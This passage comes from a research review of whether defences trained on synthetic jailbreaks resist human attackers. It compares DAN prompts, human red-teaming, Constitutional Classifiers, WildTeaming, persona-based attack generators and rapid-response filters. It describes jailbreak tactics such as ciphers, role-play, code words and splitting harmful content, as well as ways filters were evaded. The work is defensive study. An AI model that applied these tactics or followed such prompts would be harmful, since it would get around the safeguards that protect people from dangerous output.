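Training the attacker helped on both sets, including the human one. This is evidence that attackers can improve defenders on more than synthetic prompts, although the difference on DAN is about 14 prompts out of 300, apparently from a single run of each version. The other two changes mattered more. In the full system, a running average of the model's recent versions generates the training text to make learning steadier, and removing that average more than doubled the DAN rate. The way a defender learns from attacks can therefore affect its resistance to human attacks more than the quality of the attacks it trains on.

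### Fixed prompts and people who can respond

A DAN prompt is fixed text that can't adapt to a refusal as a determined person can, so even a perfect score on the DAN set is weak evidence that a defence will stop such a person. Paulus and colleagues tested released versions of two defences, RR and LAT, built on Llama-3-8B. RR failed on 1.0% of the DAN prompts and LAT on none. Li and colleagues' human red-teamers attacked RR and LAT defences built on the same model, and succeeded on 51.7% of requests against RR and 75.4% against LAT.

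These figures aren't directly comparable, because the red-teamers could try many times on each request. With independent attempts that each work 1% of the time, a person would need about 72 to reach 51.7%. But successful attacks in that study took no more than about 17 minutes on average, so the person would have to make a new attempt at least every 15 seconds or so. People succeeded mainly because they adapted, usually over several turns. The weakness of RR and LAT to people shows that the DAN set failed to predict what people can do. It doesn't show that synthetic attacks failed, since neither defense learned from machine-written jailbreaks.

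The same caution applies to GPT-5.6's perfect record against replayed human prompt injections. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Paulus and colleagues had people attack their finished defenders, so their tests of co-trained models measure resistance to human wording and tactics that were already public.

### How safety data changes the pattern of failures

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, though their main question was whether two models with the same data and safety training fail on the same prompts. As a check, they also changed the safety data.

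Chang and colleagues started with 75 models of one billion parameters each. Other researchers had pretrained three of these models on each of 25 text collections, changing only the random seed among the three. Chang and colleagues then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. About 2,000 of the prompts came from WildJailbreak, and the other 1,212 came from HarmBench's human jailbreaks, which put 300 harmful requests into 91 templates.

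For each model and prompt, they calculated how often the model failed to refuse. They then measured how closely these rates correlated between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from sampling only 20 replies. A correlation of 1 means that the two models' rates rise and fall together from prompt to prompt. The correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same text, and 0.779 for models from separate runs on different text. Random differences between pretraining runs therefore affected which jailbreaks worked much more than the choice of text did.

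The standard safety data in this study was Tulu 3's, which includes part of WildJailbreak. Chang and colleagues retrained three of the models with the same amount of safety data from other public sources. On WildJailbreak prompts, the correlation between models was 0.854 when they shared safety data and 0.390 when they did not. On human jailbreaks, it was 0.773 with shared data and 0.821 with different data.

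Changing the safety data thus changed which synthetic prompts worked, while the pattern for human jailbreaks stayed about as stable as before. The simplest explanation is that the synthetic test prompts resembled the training data. Chang and colleagues removed test prompts that overlapped with the training data word for word, but models trained on WildJailbreak would still have learned its style and its usual ways of disguising harmful requests. Models trained on other safety data would have lacked that advantage, which would have mattered more for some prompts than others.

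This fits the Self-RedTeam results, where the extra gains also appeared on prompts close to the training data. But a correlation doesn't show whether success rates fell overall. Suppose three prompts succeed 80%, 40% and 20% of the time against one model, and 40%, 20% and 10% against another. The correlation is 1, though the attacks succeed half as often against the second model. A stable pattern on human jailbreaks could therefore mean that the safety data reduces all their success rates by the same proportion, or that it has no effect.

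The two sets of prompts also have different structures. The human jailbreaks reuse 91 templates, some stronger than others, and the strong ones would tend to work better on any model. Chang and colleagues found that this explains much of the correlation between models. When they removed the average effect of each template and each request, the gap in correlation between same-run pairs and different-run pairs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Since a correlation can't be much above 1, the remaining correlation between different runs must have been no more than about 0.475. The 0.821 may therefore reflect differences in template strength as much as any lack of sensitivity to safety data.

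The judge is another weakness. It checked only whether a reply was a refusal, not whether it was harmful, and it missed many refusals. Two of the authors labelled a sample by hand and agreed with only about half of the jailbreaks it had marked as successful. If the judge consistently mislabels replies to a particular template, it will create agreement between models on the human set. The models are also far smaller than any a company would deploy.

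Neither collection of safety data was purely human or purely synthetic, so the experiment can't show which kind protects better against people. It does give a reason to test any such claim on several models, because the template that worked best on one model was still the best on a model from another pretraining run only 27% of the time, compared with 67% when only the order of the safety examples had changed. Comparing two ways of training the same starting model, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids much of that variation, but the result may hold only for that model. The variation also makes it less surprising that AdvGame affected Qwen and Llama so differently.

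### Earlier experiments outside jailbreaking

Researchers asked similar questions about simpler systems before chatbots were common. In *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on attacks that ignored real-world constraints and tested them on attacks that obeyed those constraints. The classifiers sorted text, detected networks of hijacked computers, or detected malware. Depending on the task, training on unrealistic attacks either protected as well as training on realistic ones or helped only a little. Dyrmishi and colleagues looked for the reason in how the classifiers represented the two kinds of attack internally, which is a better guide to whether protection transfers than whether the attacks look alike to a person.

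Question answering offers the closest parallel to training on synthetic jailbreaks. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), Bartolo and colleagues trained a generator on questions that people had written to fool a model, then used it to produce a much larger set of synthetic questions. Crowdworkers who wrote new questions to fool the question-answering models succeeded 17.6% of the time against a model trained without the synthetic questions and 8.8% of the time against one trained with them.

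Unlike in the DAN comparisons, people in this test attacked the trained model directly and could see its answers. The test shows that training on machine-written data can halve how often live human adversaries succeed. But the generator had learned from human attacks, so its questions probably used some of the same strategies. Crowdworkers writing reading-comprehension questions also have less reason to persist than someone trying to get dangerous instructions.

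Human attacks aren't necessarily better training data either. In a large randomised study, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), some workers wrote questions to fool a model and others wrote questions without that goal. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial sets and worse on a varied collection of ordinary ones. Attacks written against a particular model seem to have peculiarities, even when people write them.

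Repeated rounds of attack and retraining may reduce that problem. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2022), Eric Wallace, Adina Williams and colleagues had people attack a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They ran 20 rounds and retrained the model between them. The resulting model made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test set than a model trained on non-adversarial examples. This is co-training with a human attacker, and as with machine attackers, much of its value may come from the changing target.

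### Constitutional Classifiers

The strongest evidence that defenders trained on synthetic data can resist human attacks comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a system that leaves the chatbot unchanged and adds two filters, one that checks the user's messages and one that checks the reply as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both filters on synthetic data. A language model was given a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and generated examples of each.

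Anthropic then paid people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over about two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable, so Anthropic built a more practical version. In automated tests with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, this version reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

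In February 2025, Anthropic opened the improved system to the public for a week. According to the company, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got past all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for forbidden words, all of which people had long used on chatbots. The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), held up better. More than 1,700 hours of red-teaming found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

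If synthetic training protected only against synthetic attacks, as a simple version of the argument from realism implies, thousands of hours of skilled human effort should have broken the filters many times. This result is much better evidence about people than the DAN tests, because the attackers were motivated and could change their approach after each failure.

The system is easier to defend than a chatbot trained by co-training, partly because its filters cover a narrow range of subjects, mainly chemical, biological and similar weapons. The second filter also reads the answer, which has to contain the dangerous information however the user asked for it. A new persona may get past a filter that reads prompts, but it doesn't change what the instructions for a weapon look like. Attackers therefore have to disguise the answer as well, which is harder and can make it less useful to them.

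Anthropic also set a high bar for success. Someone who got a detailed answer to one question but couldn't repeat the method on the others had not found a universal jailbreak. Li and colleagues counted each request separately, so their rates of 50% or more can't be compared with Anthropic's finding of almost no breaks. A malicious user might need only one answer, though Anthropic argues that a serious weapons project would need many.

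Anthropic translated its synthetic examples into other languages and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, so its filters were trained on many tactics that people invented. Self-RedTeam's attacker had to find its own tactics, and it mostly didn't use personas. The two results are therefore compatible, since machine-written text may be adequate for training as long as it covers the strategies people use.

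The remaining breaks suggest where that coverage ended. Cunningham and colleagues describe two weaknesses in the earlier filters. Attackers could split harmful information into pieces that each looked innocent, or have the model disguise its answer, for example with code words. The earlier reply filter checked the answer without the question, so it could miss both. The new system checks the question and answer together. More training text, human or synthetic, would not have had the same effect, because the earlier filter would still have checked the answer alone.

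## Putting human strategies into attacker training

Anthropic trained its filters on machine-written attacks, but people had invented many of the tactics those attacks used. Other developers could give an attacker model a list of human tactics, have it write as a particular kind of person, or add human jailbreaks to the training data.

### Composing attacks from mined tactics

WildTeaming, the method that Jiang and colleagues used to build WildJailbreak, starts from the 5,688 clusters of tactics that they mined from chat logs. To compose an attack, a program draws several tactics and gives them to an off-the-shelf model, such as Mixtral-8×7B or GPT-4, which uses them to rewrite a plain harmful request. One classifier rejects rewrites that drift off topic, and another rejects those whose request is no longer very harmful. After a rejection, the program tries again. In a test on the small model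 Vicuna-7B, removing both classifiers raised the average number of tries from 2.46 to 3.64, though the attacks still succeeded on 95.1% of requests.

Jiang and colleagues compared WildTeaming with PAIR on 159 HarmBench requests. They also measured how often each method found one, two, three, four or five different successful attacks within 30 tries, and averaged the five rates. Two attacks counted as different if their embedding similarity was below 0.75.

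| Defender | One success: WildTeaming | One success: PAIR | One to five different successes: WildTeaming | One to five different successes: PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 93.1% | 94.3% | 88.1% | 59.5% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 98.1% | 97.5% | 87.2% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | 79.9% | 78.6% | 60.1% | 44.9% |

WildTeaming and PAIR are about equally good at finding a single attack, but WildTeaming is much better at finding several. This may be only because WildTeaming draws new tactics for each attempt, while PAIR keeps refining an earlier prompt. To find out whether it matters that people invented the tactics, researchers would have to give the same attacker an equally long list of tactics invented by a model.

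How the program draws tactics also affects how closely its attacks resemble human strategies. If it draws every cluster with equal probability, an attack with four tactics has about a 0.07% chance of including fictional justifications, which make up 5.3% of the mined tactics. If it draws in proportion to how often people used each tactic, the chance is about 20%. Equal weights cover rare tactics better but produce a much more even mix than people use. Random drawing also doesn't account for which tactics people tend to combine.

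### What training on WildJailbreak does

WildJailbreak contains about 262,000 prompts in four parts. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests and 50,050 plain benign ones that sound like them. WildTeaming then turned such requests into 82,728 harmful attacks, each using two to seven tactics, and 78,706 harmless prompts that look like attacks. One of the harmless prompts asks why left-handed people face discrimination, but uses code words and tells the model to ignore its earlier rules. The dataset pairs harmful prompts with refusals and benign ones with helpful answers.

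Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 300,000 general examples without refusals and 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak, split equally among its four parts. They also trained versions with some parts left out. The first three result columns show how often harmful requests succeeded. The last shows how often the model refused harmless prompts that look like attacks.

| Safety data added | Plain requests (HarmBench) | DAN | WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
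|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests, harmful and benign | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Attacks, harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| Attacks, harmful and benign | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| All harmful parts, no benign | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Adding WildJailbreak's synthetic attacks to training on plain requests lowered the success rate of the human DAN prompts from 43.7% to 14.0%. In Self-RedTeam, adding an attacker to training on plain requests made almost no difference on DAN once the training also included helpful replies. The results likely differ because WildJailbreak's attacks use personas and other tactics from the chat logs, whereas Self-RedTeam's attacker hardly used personas. The experiments also differ in their starting models and training methods, so this isn't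 a controlled comparison.

The harmless attacks also mattered. A model trained only on harmful attacks refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like them, and DAN prompts still succeeded 44.3% of the time. Adding the harmless attacks to training lowered the refusal rate and cut DAN's success rate to 16.0%. It seems odd that examples of compliance would make a model more resistant to human jailbreaks. Perhaps a model trained only on harmful attacks learns to refuse WildJailbreak's style, which DAN prompts don't share, while a model trained on both kinds has to detect the harmful request. Jiang and colleagues don't test this explanation, but the 28-point difference is too large to be chance on a test of about 300 prompts.

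General ability changed little. With all four parts, the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation over several turns, rose from 5.84 to 6.29. In a separate experiment, as few as 2,000 WildJailbreak examples improved safety considerably, but it took up to 60,000 to get satisfactory responses more than 95% of the time.

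The WildJailbreak test prompts come from the same process as the training prompts, so the 1.7% measures how well the model resists more attacks of the same kind. DAN is a better test of human wording, though its tactics are not new to the model. Those tactics came from the prompts of chatbot users, many of whom had probably seen DAN prompts or pasted them in.

### Giving the attacker an identity

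A DAN prompt gives the defender a persona. Some recent systems instead give one to the attacker, which might write as a student or a doctor. The defender can then remain an ordinary assistant, though the attacker can still impose a role on it.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (PCAP; Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) labels an attack as role-play only if the prompt tells the model to act as a character. A prompt that begins "As someone" and describes its writer doesn't count.

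PCAP adds identities to TAP's branching search. A model generates six fictional people, each with an age, job, education, hobbies and life story. Another model rewrites the harmful goal to fit each person's circumstances. Each person is also paired with two strategy cards, which describe tactics such as role-play, persuasion or misspelling and give examples. The attacker model runs a separate search for each person. At each step it writes several new prompts from the best earlier ones, and a judge scores the defender's replies.

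The test used 50 harmful requests, with GPT-OSS 120B as both the defender and the judge of its own replies. One human annotator checked some of the verdicts and agreed with the judge at a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This check covered the harm in the replies, and nobody judged whether the attacks resembled human ones.

TAP's instructions to the attacker include a sentence of agreement that the defender's reply should start with. Morasso and colleagues found that this sentence limited the attacker, so they removed it from PCAP but apparently left it in the TAP baseline. The table therefore shows PCAP with and without the sentence, with queries per request in brackets.

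| Attacker model | TAP | PCAP, sentence kept | PCAP, sentence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% (56) | 96.6% (133) | 97.3% (90) |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% (37) | 81.2% (262) | 98.7% (169) |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% (69) | 89.2% (222) | 98.0% (136) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% (30) | 98.0% (130) | 100.0% (88) |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 69.3% (53) | 95.2% (144) | 99.3% (99) |

With the sentence included, PCAP did worse than TAP when Granite 3.3 8B was the attacker, despite using seven times as many queries. The other attackers did better with PCAP than with TAP, with or without it, but PCAP runs six searches where TAP runs one. If six TAP searches with Llama 3.3 70B were independent and each succeeded 57.7% of the time, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some requests are harder than others, but extra searches could account for much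 of the improvement without any personas.

An ablation suggests that the strategy cards did more than the identities to raise ASR. Cards alone raised Llama's ASR by 34.7 percentage points, compared with 39.6 for cards and identities together. Identities alone mainly increased the number of successful prompts per request, by 1.42 for Llama, though the extra searches may again explain part of this increase.

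PCAP produced a more even mix of tactics than TAP, which relied heavily on role-play. PCAP used more persuasion, historical framing and simulated scenarios. Morasso and colleagues measured each method's distance from an even mix with a chi-square statistic, which averaged 6.38 for TAP and 1.87 for PCAP. But people don't use tactics equally often, and role-play is so common in forum jailbreaks that relying on it less may have made PCAP's mix less like the human one.

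### Defenders trained on PCAP attacks

Morasso and colleagues also fine-tuned three defenders on 300 successful PCAP attacks, training them to reply with a refusal that named the harmful goal and the tactics used. On 400 adversarial HarmBench prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 27% to about 85%, and Granite's and Qwen's reached 99% or more. But when PCAP attacked the fine-tuned Llama again, it still succeeded on 97–100% of requests, though it needed two to four times as many queries. Its success rate against Granite fell from 100% to 34–76%, depending on the attacker, and against Qwen from 49–91% to 8–31%.

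Llama's results are another reason not to rely on fixed prompts to test a defence. No people attacked the fine-tuned defenders, so their resistance to human attacks is unknown.

### Experts, ordinary users and stereotypes

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) adds personas to RainbowPlus, an automated method that repeatedly rewrites prompts using lists of harms and attack styles. Some personas are expert red-teamers, such as a political strategist, and others are ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. The system can keep one persona throughout or generate new ones. When it generates a new persona, GPT-4o scores how well that persona suits the prompt, and the system keeps it if its score is at least as high as the current persona's.

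The tests covered nine versions and six models, using up to 150 requests from HarmBench. Personas could raise the attack success rate above that of RainbowPlus while keeping the prompts about as diverse. The size of the gain depended on the type of persona, the particular persona and how the system combined it with the original method.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that automated personas only approximate real human perspectives, so they also built an interface in which people write their own. Eleven industry practitioners who tried it found its output useful, and its suggestions led them to explore attacks they wouldn't have thought of. They were also more reluctant to escalate harmful content when they had written the persona in the first person. A model given the same persona may lack this reluctance and write harsher attacks than the person would. The study didn't compare the practitioners'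 attacks with attacks a model wrote using their personas.

Such a model may imitate a stereotype of how a certain kind of person writes. Deng and colleagues cite evidence that assigning personas to language models can lead them to produce stereotypes. PCAP seems especially vulnerable because its instructions for inventing people list stock characters from fiction, including villains and sidekicks, and call for a character of questionable morality. The attacker must then write in that character's voice, draw on the character's hobbies and match its English to the character's education. One of the printed attacks opens with slang and deliberate misspellings, and few real attackers may write that way.

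Sampling personas at random doesn't solve the problem of stereotyping. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (Morasso, Halimi and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the method, describes random sampling as a way to avoid human bias, but a language model still writes each biography and every prompt. PersonaTeaming's fit score may add to the problem by favouring obvious matches between a person's background and the request. Researchers could check for stereotypes by giving the same requests to people with the same backgrounds as the personas and comparing the two sets of attacks.

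### Training on human attacks directly

A developer can train on jailbreaks that people wrote instead of simulating people. Jiang and colleagues used a version of this as a baseline, replacing WildJailbreak with a mixture of public safety data that included forum jailbreaks from *Do Anything Now* and two sets of human-rated replies.

Training on human jailbreaks cut the success rate of DAN prompts from 66.0% to 27.3%, but the rate for WildJailbreak attacks fell only from 71.0% to 67.7%, and the rate for plain harmful requests rose from 59.1% to 66.0%. The training therefore helped mostly against the same family of jailbreaks. Training on synthetic attacks built from human tactics lowered the DAN rate even more, to 14.0%. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the human data. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the public datasets did badly because many of their replies were merely better than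 an alternative, not good enough to copy.

Expert attacks would add tactics that chat logs mostly lack. A simple program can apply any of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues assembled, so a developer could easily apply all of them to every training request. The WildJailbreak ablations suggest applying them to harmless requests too, so that the defender doesn't learn to refuse every request written in cipher.

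### Patching after the first few attacks

Developers can also wait for a new human attack and respond quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes monitoring for successful jailbreaks and using a language model to turn each one into many similar attacks, a step called proliferation. The model summarises the jailbreak's strategy, then applies that strategy to a different harmful request. The paper's best method trains an input filter on these variants and on ordinary user messages.

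They tested this with six known methods, including PAIR, ciphers and Crescendo. For each method, they generated 1,000 variants and tested the filter on new requests. They also tested it on altered versions of each attack. For example, after giving the filter messages in a Caesar cipher or in character codes, they tested it on Morse code.

After the developer had seen one example of each method, the filter reduced ASR by 99.6% on the original attacks and by 93.6% on the altered ones, averaged across three defenders. It barely increased refusals of ordinary messages. Peng and colleagues think this is partly because training also adapted the filter to the source of those messages. Generating more variants helped a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them helped only a little. Another defense, in which a model wrote text-matching rules, worked well on the original attacks but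 lost much more of its effect on the altered ones than the filter did.

Programs carried out all these attacks, although people had devised some of the strategies. The altered versions were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show what happens when a person studies the patched filter and tries again. Rapid response also depends on the developer noticing the attack. Peng and colleagues assume the developer can identify successful jailbreaks after the model has replied, which would be hard if a cipher also disguised the reply. A patch also can't undo the first success, so it helps little if one answer is enough to cause serious harm.

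Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic uses this approach in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, the stricter protections it applies to its more capable models. They also show that attackers can exploit the approach, because anyone whose jailbreaks the developer collects can influence what the filter learns.

### Keeping human tactics in co-training

The attackers in WildTeaming, PersonaTeaming and PCAP follow instructions and aren't trained with reinforcement learning. A developer could start co-training with one of them, but rewarding it for success might make it abandon many human tactics, as the narrowing in Tava's experiments suggests. A KL penalty wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose an attacker starts with 20 equally common tactics, and one earns 0.3 more reward than each of the others. Against a fixed defender, with a KL coefficient of 0.1,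 that tactic would grow to 51% of the optimal attacker's attacks, and each of the others would shrink to less than 3%.

A better design might have the training system choose the tactic and reward the attacker for carrying it out well. The system could draw tactics in human proportions and compare each attack only with others that use the same tactic, so easy tactics couldn't crowd out hard ones. PCAP already instructs its attacker to use only the strategies on its cards, but co-training would need to enforce this through the reward. Otherwise, the attacker could mention a persona in passing and rely on another tactic. The judge would also need to be able to read ciphers.

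Even a perfectly enforced list contains only tactics its makers know. *WildTeaming* calls some of its tactics novel because earlier catalogues had missed them, but people were already using them. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) acknowledges that its attacker, which switches between strategies in a fixed library, may be unable to discover new ones because of that library. Combining old tactics may still produce something new, and a defender trained on many combinations might learn a more general way of spotting disguised requests.

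To test this, researchers would need human tactics that appeared after training. They could choose a cutoff date, use only earlier material to build the list of tactics and train the defender, and then collect jailbreaks that people wrote later. The starting model's training data would also have to end before the cutoff. Researchers should score later prompts that use new tactics separately from those that reuse old ones, since only prompts with new tactics test whether protection extends beyond the list.

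The test would also need control defenders, some trained only on plain requests and others trained against an attacker without the human tactics. Testing each defender on harmless requests that use the new tactics would show whether it recognises harm or refuses anything unfamiliar. People should also attack each defender live, because a collection of later prompts contains only attacks aimed at other models.

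Such a test would need many new tactics as well as many prompts. If success rates vary between tactics with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an average over 20 tactics has a standard error of about 6.7 points, even with thousands of prompts per tactic.
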